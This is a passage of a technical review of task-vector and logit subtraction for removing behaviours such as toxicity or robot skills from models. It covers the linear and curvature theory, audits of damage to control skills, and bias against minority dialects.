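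The definition also assumes that tasks have separate inputs, and *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) keeps this assumption when it restates the definition for language models. The assumption fits questions about fictitious authors, which are easy to tell apart from other questions, but fits toxicity poorly. "After the meeting he called her" can continue with an insult or with "back", so the target and the control are two answers to the same input, which the definition doesn't cover.

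In practice, disentanglement is a matter of degree. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied one task's vector to a model, then added a second task's vector and counted how often this changed the predicted class on the first task's inputs. They repeated this with the tasks swapped and added the two rates to get the disentanglement error. In a CLIP image classifier, the error was small near the base model's weights and grew when λ exceeded 1 for both vectors. This agrees with the common finding that the best λ is below 1.

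### The tangent-space account

Close to the base model, a straight-line approximation describes how the outputs respond to a change in the weights:

f(x; θ_base − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) − λ · τᵀ∇f(x; θ_base)

The gradient ∇f gives how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. The product τᵀ∇f multiplies each entry of the task vector by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the results. The functions this formula can produce form the model's tangent space, just as a line can be tangent to a curve at one point.

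Under this approximation, the response is linear by definition. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that disentanglement between two tasks then reduces to one equation, τᵀ∇f(x) = 0, where τ is one task's vector and x is any input from the other task.

A task vector might have the entries 0.08 and −0.10. If the gradient for a control input is (5, 4), its dot product with the vector is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so subtracting the vector doesn't change the control's logit. If the gradient for a target input is (5, −4), the dot product is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so subtracting the vector at λ = 0.5 lowers the target's logit by 0.4. Both weights affect both behaviors, so subtraction can work even when two behaviors share all their weights.

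Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning moves CLIP out of the region where its linear approximation is good. They applied task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to the linear approximation instead of the model itself, and accuracy on the tasks dropped considerably. This contradicts a popular explanation of task arithmetic, which was that fine-tuning changes a pretrained model so little that the linear approximation holds.

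For negation, however, the linear approximation worked better than the real network. The table shows percent accuracy for the smallest and largest models tested, averaged over Ilharco and colleagues' eight targets. ImageNet is the control, and λ was chosen under the same 95 percent limit.

| | Small: targets | Small: control | Large: targets | Large: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.4 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
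| Ordinary negation | 24.0 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| Same vectors, linear approximation | 14.8 | 60.3 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| Vectors trained on the linear approximation | 10.9 | 60.8 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

The second and third rows use the same vectors and differ only in the model's response. The nonlinear part of that response therefore hinders forgetting, although it helps with adding vectors. Adding all eight vectors to the small model gave an average accuracy of 71.4 percent with the real network and 57.1 percent with its linear approximation.

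Fine-tuning the linear approximation from the start gives the best results in both directions, and *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reduces the disentanglement error further with a curvature-based penalty. But the edited model then computes the base model's output and adds a correction that depends on the task vector, instead of running as an ordinary network with new weights. This increases compute by a constant factor and keeps the base weights intact, so anyone who has the system can leave out the correction and recover the original behavior, as with subtraction on the logits.

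A linear response doesn't make a model disentangled either. When a linearized model trains on a set of examples, its output on a new input x changes by a weighted sum of the similarities between x and those examples. The similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients, ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x′), known as the neural tangent kernel. A control input keeps its output if its similarity to every training example is zero, or if the weighted similarities cancel. In a CLIP model trained to classify satellite pictures, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the kernel components used for this task were much stronger on satellite pictures than on the control, pictures of cars.

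This separation comes from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a randomly initialized network on the eight tasks, and the small version averaged 48.5 percent accuracy on them. Adding all eight task vectors to the untrained network gave 5.5 percent, about the same as the 5.3 percent it scored without them. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still lists how pretraining produces disentanglement as an open question. Until it is answered, nobody can tell from examining a pretrained language model which behaviors can be subtracted cleanly.

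In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) extend the tangent-space account to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They prove an upper bound on the straight-line formula's error that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width, so halving the bound takes a network about four times as wide. They also derive disentanglement for two tasks whose kernels share no directions, an assumption they say seems quite strong.

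Their theorem on negation covers only a return to the base model. They define the negated model as the fine-tuned weights minus the task vector, which is the base model again, and prove that it does worse on the task than the fine-tuned model. The theorem doesn't cover what engineers want from negation, which is to push the weights past the base model and weaken something the base model already does.

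### Why damage grows faster than the effect

Even if subtraction leaves a control unchanged to first order, the control still suffers at higher strengths. To see how fast, expand the control's loss L, a measure of how badly the model does on it, one step further than a straight line:

L(θ_base − λτ) ≈ L(θ_base) − λ · gᵀτ + (λ²/2) · τᵀHτ

Here g is the gradient of the control's loss at the base model, and H is the curvature matrix, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. If gᵀτ is zero, the first-order term disappears and the damage is (λ²/2) · τᵀHτ. Doubling λ doubles the first-order effect on the target but quadruples this damage.

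Suppose the target's loss rises by 1 for each unit of λ and the curvature τᵀHτ of the control is also 1:

| λ | Rise in the target's loss | Rise in the control's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

Each doubling of λ halves the selectivity, which is the ratio of the effect on the target to the effect on the control. If the control's loss may rise by at most D, λ can be as large as √(2D/τᵀHτ). Doubling the effect on the target therefore requires either four times the D or a different vector with the same effect on the target per unit of λ and a quarter of the curvature on the control.

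Training makes the assumption that gᵀτ is zero more plausible, because it pushes a model towards weights where no small change would improve its predictions, and the gradient there is zero. A control that resembles the pretraining data should therefore lose little from any small edit, so a small drop on such a control is weak evidence that the task vector leaves other behaviors unaffected.

The same reasoning applies to the target, where a zero gradient is a problem. If the model already recites a book almost perfectly, the gradient of its loss on that book is close to zero, so small weight changes barely affect the loss. The remaining effect grows with λ² on both the target and the control, so lowering λ no longer improves the ratio between them. This may partly explain why negation is weakest where the model already shows the behavior strongly, as with the Harry Potter passages in MUSE.

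The expansion is reliable only for small changes to the weights. It can't predict the λ at which a model starts repeating itself or producing unreadable text, because the terms it leaves out are no longer small by then. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the harm that negation does to other tasks, which also assumes small changes to the weights, as well as nearly orthogonal task vectors.

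### Orthogonal vectors can still interfere

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, but they may still affect each other.

A control with two weights is enough to refute this. Let its curvature matrix be

H = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

and let its gradient be zero. Such a matrix arises when the control depends only on the sum of the two weights, as when both feed into the same unit. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal. Subtracting either one alone raises the control's loss by ½ · 1 = 0.5. Subtracting both changes each weight by −1, and the loss rises by ½ · (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, twice the sum of the separate costs.

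The extra damage of 1 comes from the term τ₁ᵀHτ₂, which links the two vectors through the curvature. It would be zero if H had no off-diagonal entries. The damage from each subtraction adds up exactly only when the vectors are orthogonal under the weighting by H, which their ordinary angle doesn't determine. An engineer who tests removing insults and removing private details separately, and finds the damage acceptable each time, can still get an unacceptable model by doing both.

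The interaction can also help. Subtracting (1, 0) and adding (0, 1) leaves the sum of the two weights unchanged, so the control is unaffected. In the same way, adding an expert's task vector can offset the damage from subtracting an anti-expert's, even if the two vectors are orthogonal.

Liu and colleagues argue that orthogonality is a sign of disentanglement, not a cause of it, because both result from a model using separate internal features for separate tasks. They prove that such a model is disentangled in its linear approximation and that the corresponding columns of its weight matrices are orthogonal. As evidence, they report that the angles between the weight columns of a pretrained CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees.

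Nearly orthogonal columns are weak evidence for separate features, because two random columns of 768 numbers, the width of that model, are typically within about two degrees of a right angle. A randomly initialized network has nearly orthogonal columns too, yet Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found no task arithmetic in such networks. Liu and colleagues restrict their inference to models trained effectively on diverse data, but then the angles add little to the support that the training already provides.

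They also acknowledge that their guarantee no longer applies when tasks share features, as real tasks do. A feature that both tasks use generally has a nonzero entry in one task's vector and a nonzero gradient for the other task, so the two interfere. To address this, they add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of the weight update towards orthogonality. The penalty consistently improved several task arithmetic methods in their experiments. The overlap is probably large for language, because an insult and a compliment need the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary.

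### A theorem for a one-layer transformer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, analyze a very small nonlinear transformer without using the straight-line approximation. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, the component that determines how much each token draws on the others. Each task is to assign one of two labels to a list of tokens. Some tokens equal a pattern μ, some equal its opposite −μ, and the rest equal neither. The label depends on whether μ or −μ occurs more often.

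Each task has its own pattern, and the product of the two patterns, ρ = μ₁ᵀμ₂, measures how the tasks are related. They are irrelevant to each other if ρ is 0, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. T1 is the task to keep and T2 the task to forget. The edited model is

θ = θ_base + τ₁ − λτ₂

The theorem gives conditions under which this model has a low error on T1 and a high one on T2:

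- For irrelevant tasks, any λ of 0 or more works.
- For contradictory tasks, λ has to be above a small threshold and below a ceiling of the order of 1/ρ².
- For aligned tasks, the theorem covers no subtraction at all. It applies only if the alignment isn't too strong, and only for leaving τ₂ out or adding a little of it.

The guaranteed limit on T1's error rises in proportion to λ, so the strength can't grow freely even for irrelevant tasks.

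Forgetting in this theorem is very different from the forgetting that engineers want, because the edited model never had τ₂ added to it. At λ = 0, the model is fine-tuned only on T1, and T2 already counts as forgotten under the theorem if the tasks are irrelevant to each other. A high error on T2 therefore doesn't show that subtraction erased anything the model had learned.

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The model, a small image transformer, had to tell odd digits from even ones. In T1, 95 percent of the odd digits were red and 95 percent of the even ones were green. In T2, they varied the link between color and parity. They tried strengths in steps of 0.2 and kept the one that gave the largest gap between T1 and T2 accuracy.

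| Relation of T2 to T1 | Odd digits that are red in T2 | Best λ | Accuracy on T1 | Accuracy on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 50% | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 90% | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 5% | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

For irrelevant tasks, accuracy on T2 fell to chance. For aligned tasks, it stayed at 91 percent, and the best subtraction strength was zero, so subtracting did not help. Every strength that lowered accuracy on T2 also lowered it on T1.

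The 5 percent for contradictory tasks is inversion, not forgetting. With only two labels, anyone who swaps the model's answers gets 95 percent accuracy.

A simple color rule explains all three results. A model that ignores the digit's shape and calls every red digit odd would score 95 percent on T1. On T2 it would score 50 percent in the irrelevant case, 90 percent in the aligned case and 5 percent in the contradictory case, almost exactly the measured values. The edited models probably relied on this rule, which they learned from T1. If so, a model trained only on T1 would do about as badly on T2 without any subtraction. Li and colleagues in fact report good forgetting from λ = 0 upwards for both irrelevant and contradictory tasks. The results agree with the theorem, but we can learn little from them about what subtraction contributed.

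Their test on a language model is closer to real forgetting, because the model had learned the material first. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. They then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book, made by fine-tuning the original Phi-1.5 on that book alone. At λ = 1, the overlap between the model's output and the original text fell by 37 percent for the first Harry Potter book, 35 percent for the second and 15 percent for *Pride and Prejudice*.

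The subtraction affected a book outside the task vector's training data almost as much as the target. That would suit a publisher who wants the whole series removed, but if the second book is a control, the edit was barely selective. The results follow the order of the alignments Li and colleagues had measured, which were 0.50 between the two Harry Potter books and 0.24 between the first book and Austen. With a LoRA task vector, the drops were 36, 24 and 14 percent, so the low-rank vector spared the second book somewhat more. The researchers didn't compare the result with a model that had never trained on the first book, and the highest strength they tried was λ = 1.

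Aligned tasks are the difficult case in theory and in both experiments, and they are probably the usual case in language.

### Normalizing each token or the whole text

None of these problems with curvature or shared weights arises when the subtraction acts on logits, since the weights don't change. What matters is whether the auxiliary models differ from each other in the right way. Merchant and Levy justify their method by saying that the difference between two small models approximates the difference between the base model and a retrained one. The subtraction is exact if, after every possible beginning of a text,

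log p_retrained − log p_base = α · (log p_expert − log p_anti) + C

for every next token. The constant C may depend on the text so far but not on the next token, because the softmax cancels it. If this holds, the combined system gives the same probabilities as the retrained model. For small auxiliaries with less knowledge than the base model, it can hold only approximately.

When the aim is instead to make a bad outcome rare, as with toxicity, the formula doesn't account for where each token leads, because it compares only next-token probabilities. Suppose a text begins with a or c, and all three models give each a probability of 0.5. Nothing bad can follow c, but the probability of a bad token after a is 0.9 for the base model, 0.5 for the anti-expert and 0.1 for the expert. The base model alone therefore produces a bad text with probability 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45.

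In the product form of the formula at α = 1, the expert and anti-expert probabilities cancel at the first token, so the token a keeps its probability of 0.5. After a, the bad token gets a weight of 0.9 · 0.1/0.5 = 0.18, and the harmless token gets 0.1 · 0.9/0.5 = 0.18. After normalization, each has a probability of 0.5, so the probability of a bad text is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

The alternative is to compute the weight of each complete text and normalize only once, at the end:

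| Text | Base probability | Expert / anti-expert | Weight | Normalized once | Normalized at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then bad | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| a, then harmless | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| c, then harmless | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The drop from 0.45 to 0.25 comes entirely from the second token, where the auxiliaries disagree. The further drop to 0.13 comes from the first token. The weights after a add up to only 0.36, while those after c add up to 1, because the subtraction penalizes much of what the base model would write after a. Normalizing at each step scales the 0.36 back up to 1, which discards the information that a tends to lead to penalized text. Normalizing over whole texts keeps that information, and the probability of starting with a falls from 0.50 to 0.26.

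Raising α to 2 lowers the step-by-step figure to 0.05, but the first token still splits evenly at any α. In practice the gap may be smaller, because an anti-expert trained on insults usually also learns the phrases that precede them. It would then favor a over c, and the subtraction would lower the probability of a directly.

*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) calls normalizing at each token local and normalizing over whole texts global. Most research on the difference concerns raising a single model's probabilities to a power to favor its most likely answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that doing this token by token gives a different distribution from doing it to whole texts, because the token-by-token method ignores which continuations each token leaves open. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with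 a token whose continuations are all uncertain get a probability of 0.308 with the local method and 0.213 with the global one.

Global normalization is rarely practical. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that the exact calculation has to sum over every possible continuation at each step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens.

Researchers therefore approximate the exact distribution. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines several language models over whole texts by writing many texts in parallel and updating a weight for each one after every token. Occasionally it resamples, copying texts with high weights and dropping those with low ones. In the example, texts beginning with *a* would have an average weight of 0.36 after the second token and those beginning with *c* a weight of 1, so resampling would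 cut the share of *a* from 0.50 to about 0.26. The estimate approaches the exact distribution as the number of parallel texts grows, but it is biased for any finite number. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that methods of this kind fail to sample accurately from the single-model version of the distribution with a realistic amount of computing.

Step-by-step subtraction is sometimes better than the global version. Suppose the goal is to imitate a retrained model that would start with "a" half the time and then continue badly half the time after that. Step-by-step subtraction reproduces this model exactly, giving bad texts a probability of 0.25. Global normalization would lower that probability to 0.13 and make "a" too rare, which is the same error as choosing too high a strength.

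## Damage to abilities that were meant to stay

Subtraction can harm any behavior that shares features with its target, so an engineer also needs to check the controls, which are behaviors the edit should preserve. A simple measure of selectivity is the drop in success on the target minus the average drop on the controls. If an edit lowers success on the target from 95 to 0 percent and average success on the controls from 99 to 44 percent, its selectivity is 95 − 55 = 40 points. An edit that lowers both by the same amount scores about zero, even if it fully suppresses the target.

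### What one control score can hide

This calculation only counts damage to the controls that researchers chose to test. Studies of language models often use a single control, perplexity on general text, which averages over all the test text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 0.07 percent of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, are in African-American English. Suppose an edit raised the loss on this dialect by 2 per token, multiplying its perplexity by 7.4, and changed nothing else. On test text with the same mix as C4, the average loss would rise by 0.0014, and an overall perplexity of 16.4 would become 16.42. Ilharco and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by 0.5 when they chose λ for GPT-2 Large, so this edit would have been well within their limit.

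Measuring perplexity separately for each group helps, but it can still understate the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters that discard some of a model's texts and have it generate replacements. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. For example, if a filter rejected 99 percent of texts about women and accepted everything else, texts about women would appear up to a hundred times less often. But on texts of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.046 per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5 percent.

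Tests of general knowledge can miss side effects too. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made Zephyr-7B forget dangerous knowledge by redirecting its activations, without subtracting a model. One version pushed the activations in a random direction, and another in a direction associated with positive sentiment. The two versions scored 55.8 and 54.8 percent on MMLU, but the first recognized 77 percent of negative film reviews as negative and the second only 44 percent. The researchers caused this side effect on purpose, but anyone checking only MMLU would have missed it.

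### Ten robot skills, subtracted one at a time

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much fuller check of controls. It studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The main model, MergeVLA, has about 1.4 billion parameters and could already perform ten tabletop tasks from LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark, almost every time.

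The researchers made a task vector for each of ten tasks. They subtracted these vectors, one at a time, from a model that could do all ten tasks, and tested each edited model 20 times on every task. The table gives the results at λ = 1. "Controls kept" is the success rate on the other nine tasks as a share of what it was before the edit.

| Skill subtracted | Success on that skill | Controls kept | Selectivity |
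|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 95% → 0% | 44% | 40 |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 100% → 0% | 64% | 66 |
| Open the top drawer, put the bowl inside | 95% → 5% | 51% | 42 |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 100% → 0% | 65% | 66 |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 100% → 15% | 64% | 50 |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% → 100% | 44% | −54 |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 100% → 30% | 10% | −19 |
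| Turn on the stove | 100% → 100% | 37% | −61 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 100% → 0% | 0% | 2 |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 95% → 0% | 0% | −4 |

Wang and colleagues count a target skill as suppressed if its success rate falls to 20 percent or less, and the controls as partly preserved if they still succeed at least 40 percent of the time on average. By these standards, subtraction worked for the first five skills, failed to suppress the next three, and destroyed every skill in the last two cases. The standard for controls is lenient, and even in the five successful cases the controls kept only 58 percent of their original success rate on average.

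Three skills resisted removal, and trying to remove them could still damage other skills. After Wang and colleagues subtracted "turn on the stove", the robot still turned on the stove every time, but its success on the other nine tasks fell to about a third. They write that success on the control tasks stayed high for the resistant skills. This is true in another set of tasks they tested, but false for these ten by their own figures. A larger λ didn't help, since all the skills failed at λ = 1.5.

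The damage to the drawer skill depended on the direction of the vector. A random vector of the same length lowered success by only about a quarter, and adding the drawer vector instead of subtracting it left success at 50 percent. The edited robot also failed on three rewordings of the instruction, so the damage wasn't limited to one phrasing.

### New starting positions

For each of the five suppressed skills, the researchers then looked for the lowest λ that reduced success on the target skill to zero, and tested the edited model from 20 new starting positions.

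| Skill subtracted | λ | Target | Controls kept | Success on the worst control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 0.75 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Bowl in top drawer | 1 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Plate to front of stove | 1 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 1.25 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Suppression carried over to the new positions in all five cases, though fine-tuning later restored the drawer skill quickly. The control skills kept only 52 percent of their success on average, and four of the five edits reduced success on at least one other skill to zero.

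A small increase in λ can do much more damage. At λ = 1, the robot still succeeded at the cream cheese task 15 percent of the time and kept 64 percent of its success on the other tasks. Raising λ to 1.25 reduced its success on the cream cheese task to zero, but also removed nearly all its success on the others. The researchers had chosen 1.25 using only results on the target task, so they couldn't see this damage when they chose it.

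Averages can hide large losses on individual tasks, even in the best case. After the researchers subtracted the middle-drawer skill, the robot still turned on the stove in 20 of 20 attempts. But it put the wine bottle on the rack in only 8 attempts, down from 19, and the cream cheese in the bowl in 9, down from 18. A tester who used only the stove task as a control would have seen no damage. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the result for every control, including the worst one.

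### Gradient methods and retraining

The researchers compared subtraction with other ways of removing the middle-drawer skill. Every method reduced success on that skill to 0 of 20 attempts. The table shows success on the nine controls.

| Method | Average | Worst control |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 93.3% | 85% |
| Subtraction | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.1% | 0% |
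| Gradient-Difference | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retrained model | 95.6% | 85% |

NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference combine gradient ascent with training on data from the skills to keep. Gradient-Difference preserved the control tasks better than subtraction, and NegGrad+ preserved them worse, so the extra data doesn't guarantee a better result. The retrained model performed the other nine tasks as well as the original. The robot doesn't need the drawer skill for those tasks, so the losses come from the editing methods.

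This comparison probably favors subtraction, because the researchers ran it only for the target on which subtraction had preserved the controls best. They also tested each gradient method with only one training budget. The edit itself is faster with subtraction, taking less than a second on an ordinary processor, but training the copy that supplies each task vector took 6 to 18 hours on a data-center chip.

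### Looking for a warning sign

Wang and colleagues' results show almost no correlation between the damage and the angle between task vectors, which would have been a useful predictor because it can be calculated without running the robot. They found cosines between 0.003 and 0.018 for the ten skills, where 0 means that two vectors are orthogonal and 1 means that they point the same way. Among eight of the skills, the correlation between the cosine and the damage that subtracting one skill did to another was −0.03. A strong correlation was unlikely from the start because all the cosines were so close to zero. But the result does show that nearly orthogonal vectors can interfere badly, as expected from the curvature argument.

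The other sets of tasks show the same pattern. Their average cosines were nearly identical, but average success on the controls after subtraction ranged from 6 to 62 percent. The lowest average came from a set in which every task consists of picking up an object and putting it in a basket. Subtraction suppressed three of the four targets in that set, along with the controls. The damage to the controls is plausibly due to the movements the tasks share, though the researchers call this a hypothesis.

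Another possible predictor compares how each vector shifts the model's activations on its own skill and on the others. For the ten original skills, it ranked fairly well which targets subtraction would suppress. It didn't predict which controls would remain intact, and in another set of tasks the only skill that subtraction suppressed had the lowest score.

The loss on recorded demonstrations was also a misleading measure of damage. Subtracting the drawer vector raised the loss by 0.09 and left a control skill at 90 percent, while adding two skill vectors raised the loss by only 0.05 but reduced the same control skill to zero. A robot's small mistake changes what it sees next, so mistakes can build up over a task. The loss doesn't reflect this buildup because it is calculated for each movement separately. Perplexity may have the same limitation for language models, because it measures predictions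 on text that people wrote, while a model answering a question has to continue from its own mistakes.

### How far the robot results carry over

All of these experiments took place in simulation, and most used task vectors from a single training run. Suppression itself isn't reliable at a fixed λ. Three vectors for the drawer expert, trained with the same settings but with the data in different orders, left success on the drawer task at 0, 70 and 5 percent at λ = 1.

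The damage also varies between models. On the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, subtraction reduced success on three targets to zero. Wang and colleagues describe its controls as far less protected than MergeVLA's, because they succeeded only 51 percent of the time on average. But one of the four skills tested had a success rate of just 10 percent before any edit. Among the three skills that OpenVLA could perform, subtracting one lowered average success on the other two from 77 to 68 percent, a much smaller loss than the 51 percent figure suggests. This estimate is rough because there were only 10 attempts per control. On the 3-billion-parameter π0.5, success on controls fell from about 99 to 55 percent on similar tasks and to 3 percent on longer ones.

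Robot skills should also be easier to subtract than language behaviors such as toxicity, because each skill has its own instruction, which makes its inputs easier to separate. The audit doesn't show how much damage subtracting toxicity does, but it gives good reason to distrust any claim of selectivity based on a single control.

### Subtracting several skills

Wang and colleagues tried subtracting up to five of the suppressible skills together. Adding k orthogonal vectors of equal length gives a vector √k times as long, so they divided λ by √k to keep the total change about the same size. With one skill subtracted, the remaining skills succeeded 44 percent of the time. With two, this fell to 10 percent, and with three or more the robot could do nothing. The size of the change therefore can't explain the drop.

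Subtracting skills one after another also failed. After the researchers subtracted the middle-drawer skill, the robot still put the bowl on the stove every time. When they then subtracted the skill of putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, the success rate fell to zero for every skill they tested, including putting the bowl on the stove.

They also made the vectors of the two target skills exactly orthogonal to each other or, in another version, to the vectors of the skills to keep. At λ = 1, the robot still failed at everything tested in both versions. At λ = 0.5, the control they measured stayed at 100 percent, but the robot still performed the target skills 15 to 40 percent of the time. None of the rules they tried suppressed two skills and spared the rest.

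### Minority dialects and groups

In language models, the best-documented damage affects text by and about minority groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified GPT-2 Medium in four ways and measured perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, equivalent tweets in African-American English, and tweets that mention minorities. One method, PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation, made perplexity 2.1 times as high on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 times as high on the tweets that mention minorities.

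GeDi, the reweighting method that DExperts outperformed in 2021, is closer to subtraction on the logits. Unedited GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and GeDi at its highest strength raised that ratio to almost 400. The increase probably exaggerates what a reader would notice, since a few ordinary tokens with probabilities near zero can raise perplexity enormously. But crowdworkers noticed a difference too. They judged GeDi's continuations to be more on topic than unedited GPT-2's only half as often for prompts in African-American English as for prompts in White-aligned English.

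Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in them disproportionately often. Annotators who don't know African-American English also tend to mistake it for abuse. A model trained on these labels learns to avoid the words and the dialect along with the insults.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, which left 22 percent of the documents. The model trained without the filter predicted texts about female and male actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for those about women. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English than for White-aligned ones. Among ethnic groups, the increase was largest for texts about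 Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

The classifier can make this kind of damage look like remaining toxicity. Perspective API still rated some of the filtered model's texts as toxic, and 30 percent of those contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. An engineer who keeps increasing the strength to lower the score may therefore mostly be removing harmless mentions of minorities.

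Neither study tested DExperts or weight negation, but there are good reasons to expect the same problem. DExperts was trained on the same collection of labelled comments that Xu and colleagues used, and it trains its expert by fine-tuning on harmless comments, which is one of the four methods Xu and colleagues tested. The expert can't correct the bias, because it cancels only what toxic and harmless comments have in common. If a word is three times as frequent in the toxic comments, and the two auxiliary models have learned these frequencies, p_expert / p_anti is 1/3. At α = 2, DExperts multiplies the word's probability by 1/9 before renormalizing, even in a friendly sentence.

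Later studies haven't settled the question. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) found that DExperts raised perplexity from 59 to 96 on toxic prompts. Some of that rise is hard to avoid, since a harmless continuation of a hostile sentence is less predictable. DExperts also failed to reduce threats, so an average can hide uneven effects on the unwanted behavior as well as on the abilities meant to stay. But the comparison didn't separate dialects. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports that another detoxification method worked about equally well for 13 marginalized groups. This measures how much toxicity fell for each group, so a model could do well without saying anything meaningful about any of them. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still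 lists the suppression of legitimate speech about identity as a central concern.

### Strength and fairness between groups

Scaling a task vector can also change how a model treats one group compared with another. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, studied this in hate speech classifiers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on posts about each group, such as women or trans men, and added the resulting task vectors to the base model, all at the same strength λ.

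They used two measures of unfairness. The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the classifier flags a post. If the classifier flags 30 percent of posts about women and 20 percent of posts about men, the difference is 0.10. The equalized odds difference compares the groups' error rates, so it also depends on which posts are actually hateful.

For the gender groups, accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.2, where both fairness gaps were relatively large. Above 0.3, both gaps shrank while accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. An engineer who tuned λ only for accuracy could choose a less fair model without knowing it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding the vectors improved fairness for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups.

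The researchers then added vectors for single groups to a model fine-tuned on everyone. The vector for men reduced both average gaps as λ rose, but accuracy for women stayed lower than for other groups. The vector for Native Americans widened the gaps, although overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a limit on the demographic parity difference:

DPD ≤ 2L · Σ_g |λ_g − 1| · ‖τ_g‖

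Here λ_g is the strength for group g, ‖τ_g‖ is the length of its task vector, and L limits how quickly the classifier's scores can change with its weights. The gap can grow as the strengths move away from 1, especially for groups with long vectors. But the proof assumes that the gap is zero when every strength is 1, which is much of what one would want it to establish. It also assumes that the strengths add up to the number of groups, so if they are all equal, they must all be 1. The bound therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiment that varied one common λ.

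These experiments only tested adding vectors to classifiers, at strengths (λ) from 0 to 1. They show that changing λ can shift errors between groups, but not how subtracting a toxicity vector from a model that writes text would affect those groups.

### Ways to reduce the damage

Many of these results arguably come from crude versions of subtraction. Tuning λ is the easiest improvement and can help a lot. When Wang and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.75 for the middle-drawer skill, success on three controls rose from 38 to 75 percent, while success on the target stayed at zero. The cream cheese result shows the damage that can occur when λ is tuned without checking the controls. Tuning may also have to be repeated for each model, since *UniDetox* (2025) found that both DExperts and task arithmetic gave more variable results across language models than its own detoxification method.

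Subtracting only part of the vector can also help. The robot model has one part that processes images and language and another that produces movements. Subtracting the drawer vector from the image and language part alone still suppressed the target completely, and it left the three controls at 70 percent instead of 38. But restricting the edit to the early, middle or late layers of the language model left the targets at 80 to 100 percent.

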